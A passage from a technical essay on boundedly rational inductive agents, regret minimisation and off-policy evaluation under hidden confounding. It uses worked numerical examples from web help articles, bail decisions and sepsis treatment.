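| 10,000 | 16.1 | 0.0016 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.7 | 0.00002 |

This bound holds for every sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, including one that an adversary designs. It has no failure probability $\delta$ and requires neither propensities nor overlap. But it limits only the difference between the agent's estimates and the rewards it received in the same rounds. The margins in earlier sections were for the value of a policy that may have taken few of the recorded actions, which is harder to estimate.

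The same accounts show that the agent covers every hypothesis. If the agent rejects hypothesis $i$ in some round, the hypothesis promised more than the winning bid. Its wealth must have been too small to back that promise, and so below 1. Yet its allowances up to that round may add up to far more than 1. The hypothesis must have lost the rest in auctions that it won, and those rounds serve as its test set $M$. Writing $b_t$ for its winning bids,

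$$\sum_{t\in M,\;t<T}(r_t-b_t)<1-\text{(allowances received before round } T).$$

The right-hand side goes to minus infinity. The record does too, because it subtracts promises instead of bids, and a promise is never smaller than the bid. At this step, the published proof subtracts the full promise from the hypothesis's wealth, although the auction charges only the bid. This doesn't affect the conclusion.

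Running the auction takes little extra work. The agent computes the recommendations and promises, finds the largest bid and updates the accounts. If the list of hypotheses is infinite, the agent can add them a few at a time. If each hypothesis's computing time grows at most in proportion to a function $g(t)$, the agent needs computing time of $g(t)$ times a factor that can grow almost as slowly as one likes.

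The agent needs that factor. Suppose it ran within the $g(t)$ limit and covered every hypothesis that also runs within that limit. One of those hypotheses could run the agent's own program, recommend an option the agent is not going to take, and promise 1. In rounds with a single option, or where the agent already estimates 1, it could promise 0. Whenever the hypothesis promised 1, the agent would reject it and not test it, so the agent would not cover it. The argument assumes only that the agent keeps meeting rounds with at least two options and an estimate below 1. A boundedly rational inductive agent therefore needs somewhat more computing power than the hypotheses it covers, and this gap affects what it can learn about unpredictable rewards.

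### What biased tests still permit

The auction's test rounds depend only on the bids, but the standard allows any test set, including a biased one. Suppose option X gives a reward of 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, while option Y always gives 0.4. One hypothesis always recommends X and promises 0.6. The agent can reject this hypothesis by testing X only in even rounds, because each test then lowers its record by 0.6.

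That rejection does no harm, because X pays only 0.5 on average. But the agent can reject a promise of 0.45 in the same way if it tests X only in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and takes Y in all the others. After 10,000 rounds it would have tested X 13 times and received nothing from those tests, so the record for the promise of 0.45 would be −5.85. In the long run the agent would earn 0.4 per round, so its constant estimate of 0.4 would be correct on average. It would meet the standard for this hypothesis while missing the better option.

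A more specific hypothesis rules this out. It recommends X and promises 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds. Every reward equals the promise, so no choice of test rounds can lower the hypothesis's record, and the agent must eventually estimate 1 in every odd round. Another hypothesis, recommending Y and promising 0.4, forces an estimate of at least 0.4 in even rounds. If the class includes both, the agent has to earn at least 0.7 on average, more than it would get by always taking X or always Y. Similarly, if the "take the maximum" policy from the previous section is paired with a promise of the largest number on offer, testing it only in low rounds can't discredit it.

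In a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, Oesterheld said a strength of the theory is that a hypothesis can specialise in one rare kind of decision and promise a reward of 0 the rest of the time. Methods that minimise regret generally learn only which adviser is best overall.

The tests of a rejected hypothesis are therefore a poor guide to its value. Option X averaged 0 in its 13 tests, even though always taking it is worth 0.5. The record can show that a promise failed in the tested rounds, but it can't replace an estimate of $V(\pi)$.

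The choice of tests can even determine how two agents treat each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each gains by defecting against a cooperator. Suppose each player gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose also that two agents cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate 0.6, which is less than they earn on average. In the remaining rounds, which they jointly choose at random, one agent tests hypotheses while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defection with an estimated payoff of 0.9 gets 0.3 in every test, so the agents can keep rejecting it. Oesterheld and colleagues use this construction to prove that such agents can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play in which both players get more than they could guarantee themselves with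 a fixed move.

The construction depends on carefully matched tests. On the AXRP podcast, Oesterheld said that the agents in his experiments, which used relatively simple hypotheses, generally learned to defect. He was still unsure whether agents can learn to cooperate without tuning the two auctions to be nearly exact copies.

### Which rewards the agent must match

Hypothesis coverage is useful only if the class contains a hypothesis whose promises hold up on the tests the agent chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such promises exist under each of three assumptions about an option's rewards. In each case, the hypothesis must be able to identify the option and compute the promise within its time limit.

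The simplest assumption is a guarantee. Suppose that whenever the agent takes option $a_t$, it receives at least $L_t$. Theorem 3 states that the agent's average reward is then, in the limit, at least the average of $L_t$:

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-L_t)\ge 0 .$$

The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends $a_t$ and estimates a reward of $L_t$. This hypothesis's record can never be negative, so the agent must eventually estimate at least $L_t$ in every round. Because the agent does not overestimate, its average reward must in the long run be at least the average of $L_t$. The agent that faces the offer based on its own program therefore learns to take the 0.5 in nearly every round. The theorem also implies that nobody can extract money from the agent indefinitely if one of its options is to decline and keep what it has.

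Theorem 8 assumes independent random draws instead of the guarantee. If the reward of $a_t$ is drawn independently in each round from a distribution with mean $\mu_t$, then with probability 1 the agent's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average of $\mu_t$. The hypotheses promise $\mu_t-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. The agent may use past rewards to decide when to test, but it has to decide before it sees the next reward, which is independent of the earlier ones. By the law of large numbers, the record then rises by about $\varepsilon$ per test.

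Digits of π are not random draws. They are fixed, and anyone with enough computing time can work them out. Theorem 4 covers rewards of this kind, provided that they are unpredictable in the following sense. Take any infinite set $S$ of rounds that a program can pick out within a given time limit, using only what is known before each reward. The rewards $y_t$ are random with means $\mu_t$, relative to that time limit, if for every such set

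$$\frac{1}{|S_{\le T}|}\sum_{t\in S,\;t\le T}(y_t-\mu_t)\;\to\;0,$$

where $|S_{\le T}|$ is the number of rounds in $S$ up to round $T$. The definition printed in the paper leaves out the division and requires the sum itself to go to zero. Ordinary coin tosses would fail that condition, since after 10,000 tosses the sum is typically off by about 50 and the typical error keeps growing. The average is off by only 0.005, and it is the average that the proof uses.

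The proof treats the agent's test set as one of these sets $S$, so the rewards must be unpredictable to a program with the agent's computing power, not only to the hypotheses. Suppose the agent can bet on digits of π and has just enough time to compute them, but the hypotheses do not. The alternative to betting always pays 0.3. A hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The agent could test it only in rounds where it has computed that the digit is 0, when the bet pays nothing and each test lowers the hypothesis's record by 0.49. It could then take the 0.3 in nearly all other rounds, although betting every time would earn 0.5 on average.

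With the alternating option X, a more specific hypothesis prevented this kind of rejection. Here such a hypothesis would have to predict the digits, which no hypothesis in the class has time to compute. Theorem 4 avoids the problem by requiring randomness at the agent's own time limit.

Mathematicians generally regard this notion of randomness as weak, so more sequences qualify and the theorem is stronger. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a version for rewards of 0 and 1. If no gambler with the agent's computing power can grow a starting stake without limit by betting on the rewards, then the agent earns at least 0.5 on average.

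None of the three theorems requires a hypothesis that describes the world correctly, though some other theories of agents that reason about themselves do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), for example, studies agents with beliefs about the whole universe, including their own behaviour, and guarantees that their predictions converge if the beliefs have a "grain of truth". Roughly, the agent's initial beliefs must give some weight to the universe it actually lives in. A boundedly rational inductive agent does not need such a belief, as long as the class contains a rule whose promises hold.

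### Randomised regret minimisation

The usual goal in research on bandit problems is low regret, which compares the agent's rewards with those of the best fixed option or adviser in hindsight. Calculating regret uses the rewards of options the agent did not take. Regret is also a problematic measure if the environment predicts the agent's choices. In Oesterheld's example on AXRP, there are two boxes, and the environment always puts a dollar in the one the agent will not open. An agent that alternates between the boxes gets nothing, although in hindsight the left box held a dollar half the time.

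The standard solution is to choose at random. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) notes that a deterministic learner can't guarantee low regret against an adversary that reacts to it, and uses a randomised one. If the environment can't predict the random choices, known algorithms bring the average regret down to zero. Under the same assumption, there is also a bound on regret after a given number of rounds, which Oesterheld and colleagues don't offer.

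Their objection is that low regret can mean low reward. In the Newcomb-like problem from the previous section, $p$ is the probability of taking option 1, and option 2 always pays $p/4$ more. The expected reward and regret are

$$\text{reward}=\frac14+\frac p2+\frac{p(1-p)}4,\qquad \text{regret}=\frac{p^2}{4}.$$

| Probability of option 1 | Expected reward | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
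| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Both quantities rise with $p$, so an agent that minimises regret learns never to take option 1 and earns a third of what it could have. A boundedly rational inductive agent does better if it makes no random choices. Whenever it takes option 1, $p$ is 1, so the option always pays 0.75. By Theorem 3, the agent then earns 0.75 on average.

Decision theorists disagree about problems of this kind. Many would say that the agent should take option 2 because it pays more and the prediction is already fixed when the agent chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge the controversy and give a variant that largely avoids it, in which both options pay $0.25+p/2$. Regret is then zero whatever the agent does, so low regret alone doesn't show whether an agent earns 0.75 by always taking option 1 or 0.25 by never taking it.

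*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) had earlier identified a related defect in ordinary regret, which compares a player with an impossible alternative that takes different actions while the adversary keeps reacting to the original ones. The paper describes an algorithm that finds an action after which every choice incurs the maximum loss, and then keeps repeating that action. Its regret stays low because every alternative appears to do equally badly.

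They propose policy regret instead, which compares the player's loss with the loss from a fixed sequence of actions if the adversary had reacted to that sequence. But no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adversary. Suppose a player starts with action $y$ half the time, and the adversary gives every action in every later round a loss of 1 if the first action was $y$ and 0 otherwise. The player's average total loss over $T$ rounds is about $T/2$, whereas always taking another action would have led to no loss. Ordinary regret is zero here because all actions within a round have the same loss.

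The player can limit policy regret if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ rounds. Arora and colleagues have the player repeat each action for a batch of rounds much longer than $m$ and pass only the batch's average loss to an ordinary algorithm. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the adversary reacts as if the player had always taken that action. If the algorithm's ordinary regret grows like $T^{1/2}$, the player's policy regret grows like $T^{2/3}$, so the average policy regret per round still goes to zero.

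In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026), the adversary's response can depend on the learner's current policy, including its probabilities. If we treat the Newcomb-like problem this way, never taking option 1 has a policy regret of 0.5 per round. The example is therefore a good argument against ordinary regret but not against policy regret. However, policy regret requires a fixed rule for how the environment would have responded to other policies, which is the kind of assumption Oesterheld and colleagues set out to avoid.

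The problem also affects programs that learn a value for each action, such as Q-learning. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that such programs may fail to converge to the best policy when rewards depend on the policy. It tests a different remedy on small Newcomb-like problems. Its agent plans for the worst case, meaning the lowest expected reward across a set of possible environments.

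### Slow learning, long plans and single decisions

Whether an agent meets the standard depends only on what happens in the limit, so an agent could take the worst option for its first million rounds and still qualify. The auction's bound on overestimation holds after any number of rounds, but the theorems about earning a good reward give no bound for a finite number of rounds.

With the allowance $1/(n\,i^2)$, if other hypotheses keep the winning bid at 0.4, hypothesis number 10 needs more than 0.4 units of wealth to get its first test, which takes about $10^{17}$ rounds. Changing the allowance to $1/(\sqrt n\,i^2)$ brings the first test forward to about round 430. But it also raises the limit on overestimation after 10,000 rounds from 0.0016 to 0.033 per round, because bad hypotheses get more wealth too. On AXRP, Oesterheld likewise said that speed depends on how soon the right hypothesis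 gets wealth and how much other exploration the agent does.

The agent also never finishes testing. It must occasionally retest even a hypothesis that repeatedly overestimates its rewards, since the hypothesis's bad record may just be due to bad luck. Oesterheld contrasted this with logical inductors, which work like a prediction market and can test a new trader with a stake so small that it hardly moves the prices. An agent that tests a decision rule, however, has to do what the rule recommends. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the theory treats a helicopter crash as a single round with a reward of 0, which makes no difference to the long-run average.

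By design, the theory also judges each choice only by the reward in the same round. By that standard, the agent should take a blue box that gives a high reward now even if doing so ruins the next 1,000 rounds. If the task restarts after each sequence of actions, one solution is to treat the whole sequence as a single choice. Oesterheld also suggested on AXRP that hypotheses could promise the discounted sum of future rewards, with the auction paying the winner as those rewards arrive. He thought this would probably work but had not analysed it in detail. However, a hypothesis with a good plan for 100 rounds may lose the auction halfway through to one that promises too much, so its promise has to allow for the interruption.

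Finally, the standard doesn't constrain any single decision. It requires the odds an agent accepts on digits of π to be accurate over an infinite series of bets, but it doesn't determine the odds for any particular digit. The operators of the help site, who have ten recorded rounds and are deciding whether to adopt "always B", can't get a safe lower bound from it.

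## What must be known about past actions?

To decide now whether to adopt "always B", the site has to use its log and importance weighting. For a policy fixed in advance, the importance-weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's value if the recorded propensities are correct, overlap holds and there are no hidden causes, meaning that nothing outside the recorded context influenced both the action and the reward.

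Write $A$ for the recorded action and $r(a)$ for the reward that the round would have brought under action $a$. The log holds only $r=r(A)$. If there are no hidden causes, then within a context, knowing which action the logging policy took reveals nothing about $r(a)$. For one round with context $x$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{\pi(A\mid x)}{\mu(A\mid x)}\,r\,\Big|\,x\Big]
&=\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)>0}\Pr(A=a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\mu(a\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[r(a)\mid x,A=a]\\
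&=\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r(a)\mid x,A=a]\qquad\text{(known propensities)}\\
&=\sum_{a:\,\mu(a\mid x)>0}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r(a)\mid x]\qquad\text{(no hidden causes)}\\
&=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[r(a)\mid x]\qquad\text{(overlap)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the policy's mean reward in context $x$, and averaging it over the contexts gives $V(\pi)$. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) prove the same identity for sequences of decisions, where the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. They remark that people often assume, without saying so, that there are no hidden causes.

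### Wrong propensities

A computer program that picks actions at random can record the probability of each action, even if the probabilities change with past results. The records of doctors and judges don't include these probabilities, called propensities, so analysts estimate them by fitting a model that predicts the action from the context.

An analyst can use the log to detect many errors in the propensities. If the propensities are right and overlap holds, the importance weights average about 1, and each kind of visitor's share of the total weight is about the same as its share of the visits. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (Dorn and Guo, 2021) uses the fact that correct propensities pass all such checks.

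Suppose the help site's software showed B to 30% of visitors on computers and 10% of visitors on phones, but the log records a propensity of 0.2 for everybody. The two groups are equally large. The weights for "always B" still average 1, so checking their average doesn't reveal the error. But visitors on computers get 75% of the total weight instead of 50%. Since B solves the problem for 90% of visitors on computers and only 30% of visitors on phones, the estimated value of "always B" is 0.75 instead of 0.60. The site can correct this by counting how often it showed B on each device and using those frequencies as propensities.

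### Actions missing from the log

Now suppose a new policy would show article C, which the site has never shown, in 30% of rounds. In the other 70%, the policy's choices solve 60% of the problems, which contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to its value. C might help nobody or everybody, so all that follows is

$$0.42\;\le\;V(\pi)\;\le\;0.42+0.30=0.72 .$$

The economist Charles Manski developed bounds of this type in 1990. They require only that rewards lie between known limits. A longer log makes the estimate of 0.42 more precise but leaves the width of 0.30 unchanged.

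A program that ignores the gap still produces a single number, but that number depends on an arbitrary choice. The importance-weighted average is 0.42, the bottom of the interval, because the rounds that call for C contribute nothing. If the site instead codes a solved problem as 0 and an unsolved one as −1, the same program gives −0.28, which is 0.72 on the old scale, the top of the interval. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rounds gives 0.60, as though C worked as well as the other articles. The gap is detectable from the weights, which average 0.7 rather than about 1.

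*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2013) recommends reporting two intervals, one inside the other. The inner interval covers uncertainty about actions missing from the log, here 0.42 to 0.72. The outer interval adds sampling error at both ends. If that error is 0.03, it runs from 0.39 to 0.75. When the inner interval is wide, the site needs to show C to some visitors. When most of the outer interval's width comes from sampling error, the site needs a longer log.

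### Actions the log rarely contains

Overlap can hold and still be of little use. Suppose a log has 1,000 rounds, and the logging policy took the action that the judged policy would take with probability 0.5 in half of them and 0.01 in the other half. On average, about 250 matching rounds then have a weight of 2, and about five have a weight of 100. Those five make up half the total weight. The effective sample size expresses this as a number of equally weighted rounds:

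$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1000^2}{250\times 2^2+5\times 100^2}\approx 20 .$$

The 1,000 rounds are therefore worth about 20.

A different estimator may not help much. In *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) study problems where contexts hardly ever repeat and no reliable outcome model is available. They prove that the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is then at least a constant times the average squared weight divided by $n$, with each weight scaled by the size of the possible rewards. Importance weighting achieves this rate. The constants in the proof are loose, so a better method could still reduce the error considerably. In their experiments, methods that used an imperfect outcome model achieved such reductions.

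The effective sample size can also be misleadingly large. If the smaller probability in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.01, about 61% of logs would contain no matching round from that half. The effective sample size for those logs would still be about 250, although they hold no evidence about half the visitors. The problem would show in the average weight, which would be about 0.5.

Sequences of decisions make overlap much weaker. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments by tossing a coin at each of ten steps. Only about one patient in 1,024 receives exactly the sequence a given policy would have chosen, so only about ten of 10,000 patients can be used to judge that policy. Wang's lecture slides *From OPE to Uniform OPE* (2021) show that the variance of the multiplied weights can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Weighting the situations patients reach, instead of their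 whole histories, can avoid this growth, but it works only if the recorded situation contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next.

### Causes missing from the log

In a variant of the two-device example, the log doesn't record which device a visitor used. Among visitors who look the same in the log, the site showed B 20% of the time, so the recorded propensity of 0.2 is now correct. Overlap also holds, and every check on the weights will pass. But the unrecorded device affects both the action and the reward, and the software showed B mostly to the people it helps. "Always B" therefore still scores 0.75, however long the log is.

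*Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) points out that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible. For example, a doctor may notice how ill a patient looks but not record it. If the sickest patients get a drug, the drug looks worse than it is, and if the patients who will benefit most get it, it looks good for everyone.

*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) explains why no test on the log can show whether an unrecorded factor influenced both the past actions and the rewards. The test would need the rewards that people would have received from actions they didn't get. For example, a site where B solves the problem for 75% of all visitors could produce the same log as one where B solves it for 60%.

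Kallus and Zhou describe a case in which the error affected medical practice. Observational studies had suggested that hormone replacement therapy protects women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. The Women's Health Initiative then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, the disease was 40–50% less common among women on the therapy. In the trial, researchers stopped the treatment early because the disease was dangerously more common among the women who received it. The results differed because the trial assigned the therapy at random. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

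Without any limit on hidden causes, the data give only Manski's bounds. Suppose a study has 200 patients with the same recorded traits. Doctors treated 100 of them, of whom 60 recovered, and 50 of the 100 untreated patients also recovered. If everyone had been treated, the recovery rate would have been at least 60/200 = 0.30, if treatment had failed for all the untreated patients, and at most 160/200 = 0.80, if it had worked for all of them. If no one had been treated, the rate would have been between 0.25 and 0.75 by the same reasoning. The difference between treating everyone and treating no one therefore lies between −0.45 and 0.55. With rewards between 0 and 1, this interval always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so it can never show which action is better.

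### Limiting how much a hidden cause can do

A sensitivity model replaces "no hidden causes" with a limit on their strength. The most common version, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, compares two sets of odds. Let $\mu(a\mid x)$ be the propensity given the recorded context and $\mu(a\mid x,u)$ the propensity given the hidden cause $u$ as well. For some factor $\Gamma\ge 1$, the model requires

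$$\frac1\Gamma\;\le\;\frac{\mu(a\mid x,u)\,/\,(1-\mu(a\mid x,u))}{\mu(a\mid x)\,/\,(1-\mu(a\mid x))}\;\le\;\Gamma .$$

A factor of $\Gamma=1$ means no hidden causes. The limit on the odds also limits the true weight $1/\mu(a\mid x,u)$. If the recorded weight is $W=1/\mu(a\mid x)$, the true weight lies between $1+(W-1)/\Gamma$ and $1+\Gamma(W-1)$.

Take the 100 treated patients, each with a recorded propensity of 0.5 and so a weight of 2. With a factor of 2, their true propensities lie between 1/3 and 2/3 and their true weights between 1.5 and 3. The lowest possible weighted mean gives every success the smallest weight and every failure the largest, and the highest does the opposite:

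$$\frac{60\times1.5}{60\times1.5+40\times3}=\frac{90}{210}\approx0.43,\qquad \frac{60\times3}{60\times3+40\times1.5}=\frac{180}{240}=0.75 .$$

The value of treating everyone would be 0.60 if there were no hidden causes, but with them it could be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.75. This range comes from the kind of normalised estimator that Kallus and Zhou use.

The interval is wider than the assumption requires. For 200 patients, the true weights of the treated should add up to about 200, so dividing by 210 shrinks every weight by about 5%. This gives the successes an effective weight of 1.43, below the permitted minimum of 1.5. Dorn and Guo show that methods of this kind almost always give intervals that are too wide, because they allow propensities that contradict the data. In one of their examples, a method can assume a propensity of 1/3 for people with a negative test value and 2/3 for everyone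 else, even though half of each group received the treatment.

A sharp interval contains only values that some admissible hidden cause could produce. To find it here, we can treat the untreated half as a population and the treated half as a biased sample from it. Sahoo, Lei and Wager (2022), in *Learning from a Biased Sample*, show that in the worst case for a factor $\Gamma$, the worst $1/(\Gamma+1)$ of the recorded outcomes count $\Gamma$ times each and the rest count $1/\Gamma$ times. For a factor of 2, the worst third counts double and the rest counts half. The worst third are all failures, so every success counts half, and the untreated patients' success rate under treatment is at least 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. In the best case it is 0.80. Averaging these bounds with the treated half's success rate of 0.60 gives a sharp interval of 0.45 to 0.70.

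| Factor | Normalised weights | Sharp interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.50–0.69 | 0.50–0.67 |
| 2 | 0.43–0.75 | 0.45–0.70 |
| 5 | 0.23–0.88 | 0.36–0.76 |
| no limit | 0–1 | 0.30–0.80 |

At a factor of 5, the normalised method allows values as low as 0.23, although the bare counts already rule out anything below 0.30.

Sahoo and colleagues developed their model for a different problem, in which the people in the data differ from those the decision rule will serve. They assume that unrecorded traits change a person's chance of being in the data by at most a factor of $\Gamma$, while recorded traits may affect it in any way. One of their motivating examples is a commercial sepsis alert used at hundreds of American hospitals. The developer reported that it ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 73% of the time. In data from Michigan, the figure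 was 63%, and later research suggested that differences between the hospitals' patients may explain the gap.

### Choosing the factor

Analysts can't estimate the factor from the log, so they have to argue for a value. In *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) leave out each recorded trait in turn and measure how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If leaving out education changes the odds by a factor of up to 1.5, then a factor of 1.5 allows for a hidden cause as influential as education. This comparison can't show that 1.5 is large enough, because a hidden cause may have more influence than any recorded trait.

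An analyst can also ask how large the factor must be to overturn a decision. If the current policy is worth 0.50, the case for treating everyone in the example holds for factors below 1.5. In the device example, the true odds differ from the recorded ones by a factor of up to 2.25. Allowing for that factor gives a sharp lower limit of 0.50 for "always B", which is below its true value of 0.60. Allowing for only 1.2 gives a limit of 0.71, which the analyst would think safe even though it is above the true value.

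Programs can use these worst cases to choose policies. Kallus and Zhou pick the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline, such as current medical practice. They prove that if the factor is large enough, the chosen policy is no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks as the data grow. Hess, Frauen and colleagues object in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) that this method quickly defaults to the baseline as the factor increases. They derive a formula for the sharp worst case and choose the policy for which it is best.

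In their simulations, where the robust methods were given the true factor, their method did worse than ordinary importance weighting when the hidden cause was weak and better when it was strong. At a factor of 2, the policy learned with ordinary weighting improved on random treatment by 1.31, and the one learned with their method by 1.12. At a factor of 6, the improvements were 0.09 with ordinary weighting, 0.89 with their method and 0.40 with Kallus and Zhou's.

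Hess and colleagues also used data from a randomised trial of four stroke treatments. They deleted 60% of the untreated patients with high blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with low blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the records. Their method found the best policy with the factor set to 24. But if the four treatments were equally common, those deletions can shift the odds of a treatment by a factor of only about 3. The setting that works best therefore does not reliably show how strong the hidden cause is.

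Jin and colleagues apply a similar method to two American social programmes. For job training, the standard method recommends treating nearly everyone, while theirs increasingly selects people with more education and lower past earnings as the factor grows. For Head Start, a preschool programme, the standard method would enrol no children, while theirs favours those from poorer families with less educated mothers. The recommendation depends heavily on the assumption about hidden causes, and these results can't establish which recommendation is better because nobody observed what either policy would achieve.

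For continuous actions, such as drug doses, researchers assume a limit on how much a hidden cause can distort the probability density of the chosen dose. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) lists this model alongside others that restrict how quickly the mean reward can change with the dose. That restriction can also replace the overlap assumption when overlap is missing.

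### Bail decisions

Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release or jail the defendant. Court records show whether released defendants came back for their hearings, but not whether jailed defendants would have. Judges also respond to things that aren't in the records, and Namkoong and colleagues cite research showing that psychological factors affect bail and parole decisions. Jailed defendants may therefore be riskier than released ones with the same record. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) call this *The Selective Labels Problem*.

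A method called contraction uses differences in judges' leniency to evaluate an algorithm when some outcomes are missing. Suppose a court assigns cases at random to a lenient judge, who releases 90% of defendants, and a strict one, who releases 80%. The analyst takes the people the lenient judge released and has an algorithm choose the riskiest of them to jail, until 80% of the original caseload remains free. No outcome is missing, because the records show what each of these people did after release, and those the algorithm jails can't miss a hearing. The analyst can then compare the algorithm's failure rate with the strict judge's, since random assignment makes the two caseloads alike even in unrecorded traits. However, this works only for algorithms that jail everyone the lenient judge jailed, plus some others.

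*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used judges' differing leniency in this way on several hundred thousand cases from New York City. The researchers also simulated a broader policy that could release people whom judges had jailed. In the simulation, an algorithm could reduce crime, which in the main analysis means missed court dates, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. To calculate these two figures, the researchers filled in outcomes for jailed defendants from released defendants with similar records. The estimates therefore assume that what judges know beyond those records doesn't matter much. The researchers checked how the gains would shrink if jailed defendants were riskier than their records suggest.

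### Sepsis treatment

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, requires repeated decisions about fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy called the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" on about 17,000 intensive-care admissions and tested it on about 79,000 admissions from a separate database. The policy recommends one of 25 combinations of doses every four hours. Its estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' decisions, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

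With 25 options at every step, very few patients receive the whole sequence of doses the policy would have chosen. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, warn that a handful of patients can therefore determine a policy's score. The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the policy's is also weak evidence, since doctors may depart from typical doses when a patient is doing badly in ways the records don't capture. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) examined the policy's recommended doses for individual patients and questioned whether they made clinical sense.

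Hidden causes bias an estimate more when they affect every decision. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, half the patients will recover and half won't, whether or not they get the drug. At each step, doctors give the drug with probability 0.59 to those who will recover and 0.41 to the others, so the odds of getting it are about twice as high in the first group. The true value of always giving the drug is 0.50, but importance weighting estimates it as 0.59 after one decision, 0.85 after five, and 0.97 after ten, even with unlimited data.

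Their remedy is to assume that a hidden cause affects only one decision. They argue that this is plausible for antibiotics in sepsis, because an undiagnosed condition such as heart failure may delay the first dose, while later treatment follows protocols based on recorded measurements. In a simulation with a true factor of 5, they compared a policy that gives antibiotics at the start with one that doesn't. Their bounds distinguished the two policies for factors up to 5.6, while a simple bound that divides or multiplies every weight by the factor did so only up to 1.75. Beyond about ten decisions, weak overlap made the estimates unreliable even in the simulation. The bounds also no longer hold if doctors' unrecorded impressions influence the later doses as well as the first.

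## What must be assumed about rewards?

Even with correct propensities, overlap and no hidden causes, a log gives a safe lower bound on a policy's value only if there is a limit on how bad a reward can be. Otherwise, the policy might cause losses too rare to appear in the log but large enough to outweigh everything in it.

### A loss that is missing from the log

Suppose article B solves almost every visitor's problem, for a reward of 1, but its instructions wipe the hard drive of one visitor in 100,000, for a reward of −1,000,000. The value of "always B" is then about 1 − 10 = −9. The site has been showing B to everyone, so each of the 10,000 visitors in its log has an importance weight of 1.

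In about 90% of such logs, nobody lost a hard drive and the score is exactly 1. Most of the others contain one loss, and the score is −99. The scores average −9 across all possible logs, so the estimator is right on average, but it overstates the policy's value whenever the log contains no losses.

Without a limit on losses, no method can produce a useful lower bound that is safe for every possible policy, however long the log is. For any number of rounds, a loss could be rare enough that it probably doesn't appear in the log and large enough to push the policy's value below whatever bound the site computed.

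If the size of a loss is limited, a perfect record gives a useful lower bound on the policy's value. If the probability of a loss were above 0.0003, more than 95% of logs with 10,000 rounds would contain at least one. The site can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the probability is at most 0.0003. If no loss exceeds 1,000, the policy's value is at least 1 − 0.0003 × 1,001 ≈ 0.70. If a loss can be as large as 1,000,000, the same log gives a lower bound of about −299.

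### Two bounds for limited rewards

Let $X_i=w_ir_i$ be the weighted reward of round $i$, and suppose it always lies between 0 and $b$. The simple margin used in earlier sections comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For independent rounds and any $s>0$,

$$\Pr\big(\hat V\ge V+\varepsilon\big)\;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{s\sum_i(X_i-V)}\Big]\;\le\; e^{-sn\varepsilon+ns^2b^2/8}.$$

The first step is Markov's inequality. The second uses the fact that $\mathbb{E}[e^{s(X_i-V)}]$ is at most $e^{s^2b^2/8}$ for any variable with a range of $b$. The right-hand side is smallest at $s=4\varepsilon/b^2$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2/b^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives the lower bound

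$$V\;\ge\;\hat V-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

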